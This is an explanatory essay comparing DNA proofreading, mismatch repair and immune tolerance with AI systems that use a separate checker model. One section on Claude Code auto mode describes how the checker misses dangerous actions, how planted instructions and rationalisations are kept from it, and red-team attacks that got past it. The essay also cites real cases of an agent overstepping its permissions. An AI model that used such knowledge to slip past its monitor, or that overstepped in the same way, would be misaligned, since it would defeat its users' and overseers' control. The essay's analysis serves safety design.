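# Error-checking in cells, immune systems and brains as a model for AI systems with a separate checker

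## What does it mean for a system to check its own work?

Error-checking means inspecting an output before it takes effect, or soon after, to find mistakes and limit the damage they do. Living things depend on it. Enzymes cut wrong letters out of freshly copied DNA, the immune system restrains any of its own cells that would attack the body, and the brain reacts to a slip of the finger within a fraction of a second. Developers of artificial intelligence now do something similar by running a second model or program to inspect the work of a model that answers questions or carries out tasks. Some openly base their designs on biology.

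The comparison between biological error-checking and AI systems with a separate checker is hard to assess because the word "checking" covers very different arrangements. An ordinary spellchecker has all the main parts of a checking system, and it makes both kinds of mistake a checker can make, missing some misspellings and flagging some correct words.

### The parts of a checker

The person typing is the *generator*, the part that produces an output or an action. The program is the *checker*, which examines the generator's output and can pass, reject, repair or stop it. The *reference* is what the checker compares the output with, in this case a dictionary, which Mitton defines in *Spellcheckers* as simply a list of correct spellings.

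A *miss* is an error that the checker accepts. If someone types "there" for "their", the program finds "there" on the list and accepts it. Mitton cites several studies of handwritten text in which such slips made up a quarter to a third of all spelling errors. A *false alarm* is a correct output that the checker rejects. Spellcheckers often raise false alarms over surnames, technical terms and newly coined words.

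Reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. A spelling checker with "tort" on its word list will pass "the teacher tort us". Without the word, it catches that error but also flags "tort" every time a lawyer uses it correctly. Damerau and Mays found in 1989 that people who type a rare word usually mean it, so a long list generally works better than a short one. An exception is "calender", a machine for smoothing cloth or paper. The word appears fourteen times in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, always as a misspelling of "calendar". A checker that uses knowledge of which mistakes people actually make can catch errors like that one with almost no false alarms, which is not possible by lengthening or shortening the whole list.

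*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a paper on programs that monitor a large language model's text as it appears, defines the false alarm risk as the probability of flagging a safe text, and the missed detection risk as the probability of raising no alarm over an unsafe one. The false-alarm rate is therefore a share of the safe texts and the miss rate a share of the unsafe ones, so neither gives the share of alarms that are real.

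### Three checkers in living things and one in software

In DNA copying, the generator is an enzyme. *Altered dNTP pools accelerate tumor formation in mice* says that accuracy depends on three things: how well the enzyme selects letters, its removal of wrong letters just after adding them (*proofreading*), and later *mismatch repair* by other proteins. The mechanisms of *immune tolerance* keep the immune system from attacking the body's own tissue, partly by killing or restraining immune cells that react to samples of the body's proteins. In the brain, the generator is a motor plan or a decision. Regions towards the front respond to a wrong action within a fraction of a second, often before its consequences are visible.

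The AI case is auto mode in Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets the language model Claude edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In auto mode, a second model reviews the riskier actions before they run and blocks the ones it judges dangerous.

### Four questions to ask of any checker

1. What does it compare the output with?
2. How separate is it from the generator?
3. What does it do on finding an error?
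4. Does anything adapt to get past it?

A spellchecker compares words with a list and shares nothing with the typist. It underlines any word that isn't on the list and leaves the correction to a person. Typing errors don't adapt to its checks.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker's reference has two components. The first is a set of written rules, more than twenty by default, against actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage or disabling logs. The second is the user's own messages, which determine what the user has authorised. The messages are the weaker component. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but mistaken an earlier remark for permission. A user who types "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history, but the words look enough like consent to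 mislead the checker. A spellchecker has trouble with "there" for the same reason, because its reference also contains an entry that seems to fit.

Anthropic's checker is separate from the model it checks in the information it receives, but much less so in origin. Anthropic withholds everything the acting model has written to justify its actions, along with the web pages and files it has read, so that persuasive rationalisations and planted instructions cannot sway the checker's verdict. The checker receives the user's messages and the model's actions. When Anthropic described the system, the checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which belongs to the same family as the model it was checking.

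When the checker blocks an action, it returns the reason to the acting model, which usually finds a safer route. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring in a human. Auto mode also faces opponents who can adapt, since people who hide instructions in web pages to hijack AI agents can revise an attack that fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built synthetic attacks against the checker. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

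### What a second layer is worth

No checker catches everything, so designers stack them. *Layered checking* means several checkers in sequence, each examining what the earlier ones passed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) illustrates the idea with infectious disease: vaccines, masks and hand-washing all leak, and together they still cut infections substantially. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that in computer security "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and then gives the arithmetic. If the layers have miss rates m₁, m₂ and so on up to mₙ, and they fail independently, then

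share of errors surviving = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

"Independently" means that one checker's miss on a given error carries no information about whether the next checker will miss it too.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a human researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If the two fail independently, 6% of hazards get past both (0.2 × 0.3), and a single reviewer would have to catch 94% to do as well. More layers can lower the failure rate much further. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails one time in a hundred with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten techniques fail together is one in ten billion. *SAGE* (2026), a design for layered AI safeguards, calls such independence "an engineering aspiration,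 not a default fact".

Cells check newly copied DNA in two stages, proofreading and then mismatch repair. By the estimates in *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading*, a human cell must copy about 12.8 billion letters to divide, and the copying enzymes insert a wrong one roughly once in 100,000, which makes more than 120,000 errors. Proofreading misses about one in a hundred of those, leaving some 1,280. Mismatch repair misses about one in a thousand of the remainder, leaving about one error in total. Together, the two stages miss about 1 in 100,000 errors. Multiplying the two miss rates is valid here because the rate for mismatch repair applies to the errors that proofreading left behind. If someone instead tests two checkers separately, each on a fresh set of errors, and multiplies their miss rates, they are assuming that the checkers miss errors independently without having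 measured it.

Adding layers also increases false alarms, which the formula leaves out. If any layer can reject an output, and each of ten independent layers wrongly rejects 1% of good outputs, a good output has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of passing them all. The stack that lets through one error in ten billion would therefore reject nearly 10% of good outputs.

### Why most alarms are false when errors are rare

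A 1% false-alarm rate is high when errors are rare. If an AI system took 1,000,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, a checker that caught 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 95 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

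Of 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, which is 0.94%. In general, if p is the share of outputs that are harmful, d the share of harmful outputs that the checker catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

When p is one in ten thousand, false alarms far outnumber real ones. Raising the detection rate, d, to 100% increases the share of real alarms to only 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate, f, tenfold increases it to about 9%, and f would have to fall to roughly one in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be real.

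People find this surprising, and overlooking p, the base rate, is called the base-rate fallacy. In the standard example, a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive then has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson applied the same reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small office whose machines write a million log records a day, with two break-ins that each touch ten records. Even a detector that never missed a break-in would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. His inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion hardly depends on their exact values. The false-alarm rate is what limits such a detector, and even large differences in its ability to catch intrusions barely matter.

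The fallacy also appears in tests of AI checkers. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki audited eleven evaluations of programs meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. They then tested their own detectors at a more realistic attack rate of 2%. One detector ranked a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random clean one about 88% of the time, but at its working threshold it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one.

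Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a checker is useful either. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that a program for predicting rare events can be 99% accurate while detecting none of them. In the example of the million actions, a checker that passed everything would be right 99.99% of the time, while the useful checker, with its 9,999 false alarms, would be right only about 99% of the time.

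How much the false alarms matter depends on who has to deal with them. Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations and mills, and judged that most would have lost all faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. Anthropic has since measured something similar in people who approve an AI agent's commands one by one. Each approval prompt is in effect an alarm, and nearly all of those in the study were false. The 1,053 paid testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which the testers refused 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

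A false alarm is much less disruptive when it goes back to a machine. According to Anthropic, a false alarm in auto mode leads to one retry. Anthropic also reduces the number of false alarms by having a slower check re-examine whatever a fast one has flagged, which lowered the false-alarm rate on its employees' real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%. This is the reverse of layered checking, since the second check examines what the first rejected, and it increases misses instead of reducing them. On a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%.

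### What an analogy can establish

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument from analogy as one which infers that, because two things are alike in certain known respects, a further feature of one probably or plausibly belongs to the other. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Since pointed rods attracted the fluid, he reasoned that they might also attract lightning. He did not treat the list as proof, and called for an experiment to test the idea.

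Analogies with biology can help engineers choose which ideas to test. An engineer who learns that cells check DNA a second time, with different proteins, can try a similar mechanism. Analogies can also help predict failures. An immune system sometimes attacks healthy tissue, so a security program modeled on one may well mistake legitimate traffic for an attack, and its designer knows to measure how often that happens.

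The success of mismatch repair is excellent evidence about cells, but an analogy cannot show that a similar mechanism will work in an AI system. On the usual account, evidence confirms a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more probable than existing knowledge already does, and the similarities in an analogy are part of that existing knowledge. Some philosophers of physics hold that experiments on one system, such as laboratory imitations of black holes, can confirm claims about another. This view is controversial, and it relies on an exact match between the equations for the two systems. Nobody has matching equations for a cell and a language model.

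One important difference can make an analogy fail, however many similarities there are. Physicists once relied heavily on fluid flow to explain heat conduction. A fluid is conserved as it flows, and according to the philosopher Mary Hesse, the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not. It is sensible to find out what makes a mechanism work in its original setting, then look for the same thing in the new one. Mismatch repair works because the cell still has the original DNA strand and can correct the copy to match it. An AI system that has just answered a question nobody has answered before may have no equivalent reference for correcting its answer.

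## How do cells catch errors when they copy DNA, and what happens when the checks fail?

When a cell copies its DNA, it can check each new strand against the original. DNA has two strands, each a long string of the chemical letters A, C, G and T. The letters pair up across the strands, A with T and C with G. Before dividing, a cell pulls the strands apart and builds a new partner for each, so every new letter goes in opposite an old one that determines what it should be. A human cell has about 6.4 billion letter pairs, so it must copy about 12.8 billion letters before it divides.

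If the cell puts a T opposite a G when it copies DNA, the result is a mismatch. The cell can still correct it, because a G in the original strand means the new letter should have been a C. But if the mismatch lasts until the next round of copying, the strands separate and the T pairs with an A. The error is now a mutation, and no check that compares the two strands can find it, because T and A are a normal pair.

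*Volatility of Mutator Phenotypes at Single Cell Resolution* (Kennedy, Schultz and colleagues, 2015) reports that eukaryotes, the group that includes yeast and humans, make less than one mutation per billion letter pairs copied. For a human daughter cell, that means fewer than about six new mutations. The earlier estimate of about one surviving error per division is below that limit.

### Choosing the letter

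An enzyme called a polymerase copies DNA. It holds the growing end of the new strand against the old one while loose letters drift in and out. A letter that pairs correctly with the old strand fits the enzyme's active site and quickly joins the new strand, while a mismatched letter fits badly and usually drifts off.

Measuring how accurate this selection is by itself requires switching off the later checks. Tanneur, Dervyn and colleagues (2025), in *The mutational landscape of Bacillus subtilis conditional hypermutators shows how proofreading skews*, did this in a common soil bacterium. They gave the bacteria faulty genes for proofreading, mismatch repair, or both, and used a chemical to turn those genes on. Each day they picked one colony at random from each line of bacteria and grew the next generation from it, so natural selection had little opportunity to remove harmful mutations. They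 then sequenced the genomes and counted the mutations.

With both proofreading and mismatch repair off, the polymerase made 5.7 errors per ten million letter pairs in each generation, or about 2.4 errors each time the bacterium divided, since its genome has 4.2 million pairs. The rate fell to one error in about 14 generations with proofreading alone, and to one in about 700 with both checks working. The last figure comes from earlier, much larger experiments on a closely related strain, because Tanneur and colleagues' own normal bacteria produced only one substitution.

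### Checking the letter just added

An enzyme called an exonuclease proofreads the new strand by removing letters from its end. It is part of the polymerase in *Bacillus subtilis*, but in the gut bacterium *E. coli* it is a separate protein that travels with the polymerase. A mismatched end fits poorly and slows the polymerase, which gives the exonuclease time to cut off the last few letters. The polymerase then copies that stretch again.

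The exonuclease and the polymerase both depend on how well the new letter fits the same old strand, so it isn't obvious why a second check should help. John Hopfield in 1974 and Jacques Ninio in 1975 independently worked out the explanation, which biologists call kinetic proofreading. It applies to many enzymes that have to distinguish between similar molecules, including the ones that build proteins.

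Suppose that right and wrong letters arrive at an enzyme equally often, but that wrong ones leave faster. Call the leaving rates r for right letters and w for wrong ones. If the enzyme waits a while before using a letter, the ratio of wrong to right letters bound to it settles at

f = r / w

The ratio of wrong to right letters bound, f, depends on how much more tightly the right letter binds. Reducing f to one in 10,000 takes a difference in binding energy of 9.2 times the thermal energy, more than a single mismatched letter usually provides. Waiting longer doesn't lower f, because letters keep arriving and leaving.

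The way past this limit is to add a step that cannot run backwards. The enzyme spends energy to move the bound letter into a second state. From there the letter can either leave or go forward into the product, at a rate p. A right letter goes forward with probability p/(p + r), and a wrong one with probability p/(p + w). Since wrong letters were already down to a fraction f when they entered the second state,

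wrong letters per right letter in the product = f × (p + r) / (p + w)

When p is much smaller than r, the second factor is close to r/w, which equals f, so the error ratio is close to f². When p is much larger than w, the second factor is close to 1 and the extra step barely reduces the error ratio.

The improvement is expensive. Take an enzyme with f = 1/100, where right letters leave once a second on average and wrong ones a hundred times a second:

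| Forward rate p, per second | Right letters kept | Wrong letters kept | Error ratio in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 9.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 1% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.1% | about 1 in 9,100 |

To get near the theoretical limit of one error in 10,000, the enzyme has to throw away ten right letters for every one it keeps. It uses energy each time and works slowly. Further steps of the same kind could bring the error ratio towards f³, f⁴ and so on, but each would add more waste.

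The scheme also requires letters to enter the second state almost entirely from the first. If the step between the two states could easily run backwards, they would settle into a single equilibrium and the ratio would return to f. Letters that leave the second state must not re-enter it directly, because they would then skip the first test.

In DNA copying, joining a letter to the new strand is the irreversible step, and the exonuclease provides a separate way to remove that letter. The exonuclease also removes some correct letters. These false alarms use energy and time but do no lasting damage, because the polymerase can use the old strand to put the same letter back.

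Real proofreading falls far short of the theoretical limit. In *B. subtilis* it cuts errors about 34-fold, and it works worst on the errors that the polymerase makes most often. Tanneur and colleagues compared the rates of one class of error, swaps between letters of similar shape, across 64 different settings in the genome. If γ is the polymerase's own rate for a particular error, and d the probability that proofreading detects and removes it, the rate afterwards is

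e = γ(1 − d) / (1 − γd)

The denominator allows for the polymerase repeating its mistake on the second attempt, but γ is so small that this has little effect. If d were the same for every error, proofreading would make them all rarer by the same factor. Instead, the differences between settings roughly doubled on a logarithmic scale, so an error ten times as common as another before proofreading was about a hundred times as common after it. This requires the chance of escaping proofreading to rise in proportion to γ.

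The theory predicts this if the polymerase and the exonuclease respond to the same differences in fit, because a wrong pair that the polymerase accepts would then tend to escape the exonuclease too. The pattern is broad, and individual settings vary considerably around it (the correlation between error rate and escape from proofreading was 0.46). The other class of errors was too rare to test properly.

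### Finding the original strand

Mismatch repair in *E. coli* starts when a protein called MutS finds a mismatch. MutS recruits a second protein, MutL, which activates a third, MutH. MutH cuts one strand at a nearby site. Other enzymes then unwind the cut strand and destroy it from the cut to a point past the mismatch, and a polymerase fills the gap.

Whether the repair corrects the error depends on which strand MutH cuts. If a T was wrongly placed opposite a G, replacing the T with a C restores the original sequence, while replacing the G with an A leaves a mutation in an equally well-matched pair.

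Detecting mismatches reduces mutations only if repair proteins can also identify the original strand. If they found every mismatch but picked a strand at random, the result would be no better on average than having no repair. An unrepaired mismatch produces one normal copy and one mutated copy at the next round of copying. Random repair produces two normal copies or two mutated ones, with equal probability, so on average half the copies carry the mutation either way. Of the roughly 1,280 errors that reach mismatch repair in a human cell, random repair would immediately make about 640 permanent, whereas real repair leaves about one.

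*E. coli* identifies the original strand by a chemical mark. *The Symmetrical Wave Pattern of Base-Pair Substitution Rates across the Escherichia coli* (Niccum, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how this works. An enzyme called Dam attaches a methyl group to the A wherever the sequence GATC occurs. Dam lags behind the copying machinery, so for a few minutes only the old strand carries the marks. MutH cuts only the unmarked strand.

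Once Dam has methylated the new strand, MutH can no longer cut it, and the chance to repair the error is lost. *Real-time monitoring of replication errors' fate* (Enrico Bena, Ollion and colleagues, 2024) tracked more than 20,000 copying errors in living bacteria growing single file in tiny channels. A fluorescent label on MutL produced a bright dot wherever MutL gathered at an error. Successful repair took about 40 seconds, and the dot then vanished. About 1% of the dots lasted much longer, typically until the next round of copying turned the error into a mutation.

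That 1% matches the share of errors that mismatch repair was already known to miss. So in many of the misses, the cell had found the error but failed to correct it in time. Making cells produce extra MutH reduced these failures by at least half. Removing Dam also reduced them, but that result is harder to interpret because without Dam neither strand carries a mark, and a vanished dot shows only that the cell rewrote one of them. The method also can't detect errors that MutS never found, because they would produce no dot.

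Two failures in the same line of cells came within 40 minutes of each other more often than a constant failure rate would produce, which suggests that individual cells go through short spells of poor repair. The cells with failures were not making more errors than the others, so a heavy workload was not the cause.

Few organisms use methylation in this way. *Spatial coupling between DNA replication and mismatch repair in Caulobacter crescentus* (Chai, Terrettaz and Collier, 2021) notes that only a subset of one group of bacteria has MutH and Dam. In most other species, including humans, MutL or its equivalent does the cutting, and how it recognises the new strand is still unclear. One clue may be the gaps that copying leaves in a new strand before another enzyme seals them. In yeast, too much of the sealing enzyme raises the mutation rate, and delaying the enzyme gives repair more time. Chai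 and colleagues found another clue in *Caulobacter*, a freshwater bacterium, where MutL has to be close to the copying machinery for repair to work. MutS can do its job without being recruited to that machinery.

Some errors get past both checks because of the sequence around them. *Extended sequence context shapes mutational bias in Escherichia coli* (Jago, Green and colleagues, 2026) pooled 117,807 mutations from 32 experiments. One kind of error was unusually common at an A followed by three or more Cs, even in bacteria with both checks working. The strands probably slip out of line along the repeated letters and then slip back, leaving a wrong letter at the end of the run. A similar hotspot, at a G followed by three or more Cs, is clear when either check is missing but almost disappears when both are present.

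### When one layer overloads the next

In bacteria, switching off proofreading raises the mutation rate by a different factor depending on whether mismatch repair is working, so the miss rates of the two layers don't simply multiply.

In the *E. coli* data that Jago and colleagues pooled, losing mismatch repair raised the mutation rate about 120-fold, and losing proofreading raised it about 4,000-fold. Proofreading itself accounts for a factor of only about 50 in that 4,000. The rest comes from the near-collapse of mismatch repair, which normally removes more than 99% of the errors that reach it but removes only about a third when proofreading is lost. *The Spectrum of Replication Errors in the Absence of Error Correction Assayed* (Niccum, 2018) reports that once proofreading has gone, removing mismatch repair as well raises the mutation rate only another 1.5-fold. Losing both therefore raises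 the rate about 6,000-fold (4,000 × 1.5), which is about 50 times the increase from losing mismatch repair alone (6,000 ÷ 120). Niccum and colleagues nevertheless credit proofreading with the full 4,000-fold improvement in accuracy.

The same effect is weaker in *B. subtilis*. The table shows the factor by which each check reduces the mutation rate, with and without the other check working.

| | Proofreading, other check on | Proofreading, other check off | Mismatch repair, other check on | Mismatch repair, other check off |
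|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 4,000 | 50 | 120 | 1.5 |
| *B. subtilis* | 164 | 34 | 50 | 10 |

The usual explanation is that mismatch repair has a limited capacity and the extra errors exceed it. Experiments in *E. coli* provide good direct evidence for this. Tanneur and colleagues cite experiments in which cells with defective proofreading had weak mismatch repair, which recovered when the cells made more of the repair proteins. In another *E. coli* strain, the loss of proofreading caused by the *dnaQ926* mutation is fatal unless the cells carry extra copies of the gene for the repair protein MutL, or a polymerase that makes fewer errors.

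For *B. subtilis*, the evidence comes from a mathematical model that fits the data if mismatch repair can handle up to about four errors per generation. Without proofreading, the average is only 2.4 errors, so most rounds of copying stay within that limit, but some exceed it by chance. By the model's estimate, less than 10% of errors arise while repair is saturated, yet they produce at least 75% of the mutations. A different model can also reproduce the measured rates, by assuming that proofreading and mismatch repair each specialise in errors the other tends to miss. But it uses six adjustable quantities to explain four measured rates, so it could fit almost any data, and it conflicts with the widely accepted view that both checks mostly target the same copying errors.

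Overload could matter a great deal in a cell as large as a human one. By the estimates given earlier, the polymerase makes around 128,000 errors per division. If proofreading stopped and mismatch repair still missed one error in a thousand, about 130 errors would survive. If mismatch repair did as badly as it does in *E. coli* without proofreading, about 85,000 would survive. The bacterial figure may well not apply to human cells, but the gap shows how far off a calculation can be if it assumes that a later check works equally well under any load.

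### How many errors can a cell survive?

Yeast cells die if they lose both mismatch repair and the proofreading of one of their main polymerases, Pol δ. Herr, Ogawa and colleagues (2011), in *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast*, investigated how high the mutation rate must be to kill the cells. They made 21 changes to the proofreading part of Pol δ, each weakening it to a different degree, and put them into yeast with and without the mismatch repair protein Msh6. To measure the mutation rate, they used canavanine, a poison that kills yeast unless a mutation has disabled the gene *CAN1*. Counting the survivors gives the rate at which copying errors disable one typical gene.

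All 21 changes were harmless to growth as long as mismatch repair worked, but four were lethal without it. Cells lacking Msh6 could still form colonies with the changes that had raised the mutation rate two- to eightfold in cells with Msh6, but not with those that had raised the rate 25- to 50-fold.

With more strains, Herr and colleagues located the limit more precisely. Colonies looked normal up to about 100 times the usual mutation rate. Above that they grew slowly, and they stopped forming at around one knocked-out copy of *CAN1* per thousand divisions, well over 1,000 times the usual rate. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so at that rate a cell loses about six genes each time it divides, including, on average, one it cannot live without.

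When the researchers raised the mutation rate slightly by removing a second part of mismatch repair, strains near the limit died, as this explanation predicts. Yeast with two copies of every gene can survive about 10,000 times the normal mutation rate, presumably because when a mutation disables one copy, the other still works.

In the same experiments, Pol δ's proofreading in yeast reduced errors about 163-fold when mismatch repair was off, and mismatch repair reduced them about 157-fold when proofreading was off. Yet removing Msh6 from yeast with normal proofreading raises the mutation rate only about fivefold. Each check seems to compensate for the loss of the other, the opposite of what happens in bacteria. This is probably because many of the mutations in healthy yeast come from chemical damage and other sources that neither check can correct. Those mutations remain even when both checks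 work, so a check looks less effective than it is when most of the errors it could have caught are already gone.

Some yeast cells survived. Herr and colleagues collected 113 independent survivors, and 39 of them had a second change in Pol δ that made it more accurate, in some cases bringing the mutation rate back to normal. The other 74 had changes elsewhere in the genome. In *B. subtilis*, all four lines that lacked both checks also evolved lower mutation rates during the experiment, one of them by a factor of about 50.

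The mutation rate can also vary widely from one cell division to the next, which an average doesn't show. Kennedy and colleagues took yeast that lacked Msh6 and the proofreading of Pol ε, another main polymerase, and separated each daughter cell from its mother under a microscope. They then sequenced the daughters' descendants to work out in which division each mutation had arisen. They found 237 mutations in 87 divisions, spread far more unevenly than a single rate would produce. The model that fit best had two rates, one ten times the other, with about 65% of divisions at the higher rate. What switches a cell between the two rates is unknown.

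### Checkpoints

Cells also have checkpoints, which halt division until the cell has dealt with a physical problem, such as a broken chromosome or DNA it has not finished copying. They do little about an ordinary mutation, because DNA with a wrong letter is physically sound if that letter has a matching partner. The yeast cells that had lost both checks divided a few times and then stopped at many different stages. A checkpoint would have stopped them all at the same stage, so Herr and colleagues concluded that the cells were dying mainly from broken genes.

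In human cells, much of the response to DNA damage depends on a protein called p53. Damage makes p53 build up, and p53 switches on genes that halt division. If the damage is severe or lasts too long, p53 can switch on other genes that make the cell kill itself. About half of human cancers have a mutation in the gene for p53. A cell without working p53 can keep dividing with damage that would have stopped or killed a normal cell.

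A checkpoint can also let a cell divide before its DNA is repaired. A yeast cell with a broken chromosome it cannot repair stops dividing for several hours, then often divides anyway, which biologists call checkpoint adaptation. This makes some sense for a single-celled organism, which will leave no descendants if it never divides but has at least a small chance of leaving some if it does. The tradeoff is different in an animal, because the body can replace a lost cell but may not survive one that keeps dividing with damaged DNA.

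### Cancers that begin with a failed check

People with Lynch syndrome inherit one faulty copy of a mismatch repair gene, most often a human counterpart of the genes for MutS or MutL. Their cells repair mismatches normally because the other copy still works. But if a cell in the bowel or the lining of the womb loses the second copy, all its descendants accumulate mutations much faster, and the risk of cancer in those tissues is high. The inherited fault causes no outward signs by itself, so many people learn that they have the syndrome only after they or a relative develop cancer. Their tumours can often be recognised by changes in the length of short repeated sequences throughout the genome, which occur because the polymerase tends to slip on repeats and the cells can no longer correct the resulting mismatches.

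Inherited faults in proofreading also lead to cancers of the bowel and womb, and tumours can acquire such faults as they develop. Many of these faults affect *POLE*, the gene for the main part of Pol ε. Tumours develop much faster when cells lose mismatch repair as well as proofreading. Herr and colleagues suggest that a high mutation rate may help a tumour early on and become a burden later. If so, some tumours may evolve greater accuracy again, as their yeast did.

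Tumours with *POLE* mutations have some of the highest mutation counts of any cancer, often even when mismatch repair still works. Loss of proofreading alone does not seem enough to explain this, because switching off the proofreading of Pol ε in Kennedy and colleagues' yeast raised the mutation rate only about threefold when mismatch repair was intact. The *POLE* mutation most common in tumours has a far larger effect when its equivalent is put into yeast. It changes the exonuclease, the part of the enzyme that proofreads, but it also seems to make the copying worse. The end of the new strand can no longer reach the exonuclease properly, and the altered polymerase continues copying past mismatches that would normally make it stall.

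## How does the immune system avoid attacking the body, and why does it sometimes fail?

When a cell repairs a mismatch in its DNA, it can read the correct letter from the old strand. The immune system has no such reference, because it has to recognise viruses and bacteria that the body has never met, including some that did not exist when the person was born. Instead, it makes detectors at random and then disables those that would attack the body.

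Many of these detectors are T cells, a kind of white blood cell. Killer T cells destroy infected cells, and helper T cells alert other parts of the immune system. Nearly every cell in the body cuts up samples of its proteins and displays the fragments, called peptides, on its surface. A larger molecule called MHC holds each peptide. A T cell's receptor binds to only some peptides. If it binds strongly to a piece of viral protein, the T cell may attack.

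Each developing T cell builds its receptor genes by joining segments picked largely at random. The Nobel Prize's background paper on the 2025 prize in medicine, *They understood how the immune system is kept in check*, puts the number of possible receptors above 10¹⁵. According to *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire* (Sodi, Cowley and colleagues, 2026), a person has at least 100 million different receptors among the T cells that have yet to meet a target. Nothing in the joining process prevents a receptor from binding to the body's own peptides.

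Checking therefore happens at two levels. A mature T cell checks the body's cells for infection, but its own receptor was assembled at random, so another checker has to examine the T cell first. If that checker misses a T cell that reacts to healthy tissue, the T cell can later attack that tissue. Each such attack is a false alarm, and enough of them cause an autoimmune disease.

### The test in the thymus

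The first checker is the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone where T cells mature. Immunologists call its work central tolerance. Positive selection first keeps the cells whose receptors can bind to the body's MHC molecules, while the rest, which would be useless, die. Negative selection then acts on cells that bind too strongly to the body's own peptides. Many of these self-destruct, but others may replace their receptors, stop responding, or take up a different role, according to *Central tolerance* (McCaughtry and Hogquist, 2008).

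Negative selection tests T cells against a sample of the body's proteins, but many of those proteins would not normally be present in the thymus. Insulin, for example, comes from the pancreas. A gene called AIRE largely solves this problem by making certain thymus cells switch on thousands of genes that are otherwise active only in particular tissues. Each of these thymus cells displays only some of the resulting proteins, so a T cell has to come into contact with many of them to be tested against a good sample.

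A developing T cell probably doesn't have time to meet all of the body's own peptides. *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance* (Mora and Walczak, 2023) reports that a T cell spends four or five days being tested and meets about 500 cells that display peptides. The body has about 20,000 genes, each yielding some 300 possible peptides, and MHC molecules display perhaps 1–5% of them, or 60,000 to 300,000 self-peptides. A T cell tests itself against roughly 7,000 of these, or 2–10%. The 7,000 is a model-based estimate, inferred from how rarely mature T cells respond to any given peptide. Sodi and colleagues cite a similar range, 1–5%.

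A small sample would be enough if the body's peptides had some common feature that foreign ones lacked. Two studies that Mora and Walczak discuss looked for such a feature and found only statistical differences too small to be useful. Many peptides from pathogens differ from the nearest human peptide by a single amino acid, the building block of proteins. Evolution is another reason to doubt that a simple rule could tell the two apart, because any pathogen whose peptides passed as the body's own would escape detection and spread.

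### How many self-reactive cells get through?

For years the evidence suggested that very few T cells that react to the body's own peptides survived the thymus. In the 1980s, researchers engineered mice so that most of their T cells carried the same receptor, which recognized one of the mouse's own peptides, and the thymus killed nearly all of those cells. But the engineered receptors usually came from the T cells that responded best to the peptide, appeared unusually early in development, and were far more common than any natural receptor.

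In *Clonal Deletion Prunes, but does not Eliminate Self-Specific αβ CD8+ T Lymphocytes* (2015), Yu, Jiang and colleagues counted self-reactive killer T cells in healthy blood donors. They attached copies of a chosen peptide to fluorescently labelled clusters of MHC molecules, which stick to T cells with matching receptors. They then pulled out those T cells with magnetic beads and counted them.

They began with four foreign peptides, from HIV, hepatitis C, cytomegalovirus and bird flu. Tests or circumstances indicated that the donors had never been exposed to these viruses. Between one in 100,000 and one in a million killer T cells recognised each peptide. For four of the body's own peptides, the range was mostly one in 10,000 to one in a million, so self-specific cells were no rarer than foreign-specific ones.

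This comparison can't show how many cells the thymus removed, because more T cells may have matched the self-peptides to begin with. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by using a peptide from SMCY, a protein encoded on the Y chromosome, which is foreign only to women. On average, one in 200,000 killer T cells recognised the peptide in nine men, compared with one in 68,000 in seven women. If the two sexes start with similar numbers, men lose about two-thirds of these cells.

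The groups were small, and a similar comparison in ten mice found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers also left out an eighth woman, in whom one cell in 350 recognised the peptide. She had recently given birth to a son, and her T cells had probably multiplied after exposure to his protein during pregnancy.

Lines of T cells grown from men killed male target cells about as efficiently as lines grown from women, so the men's surviving cells were not just weak binders. But when the researchers took cells fresh from the blood and exposed them to the peptides they recognize, the foreign-specific cells multiplied and the self-specific cells dwindled. Immunologists call this unresponsive state anergy. A much stronger artificial stimulus made the self-specific cells grow, so the state is reversible.

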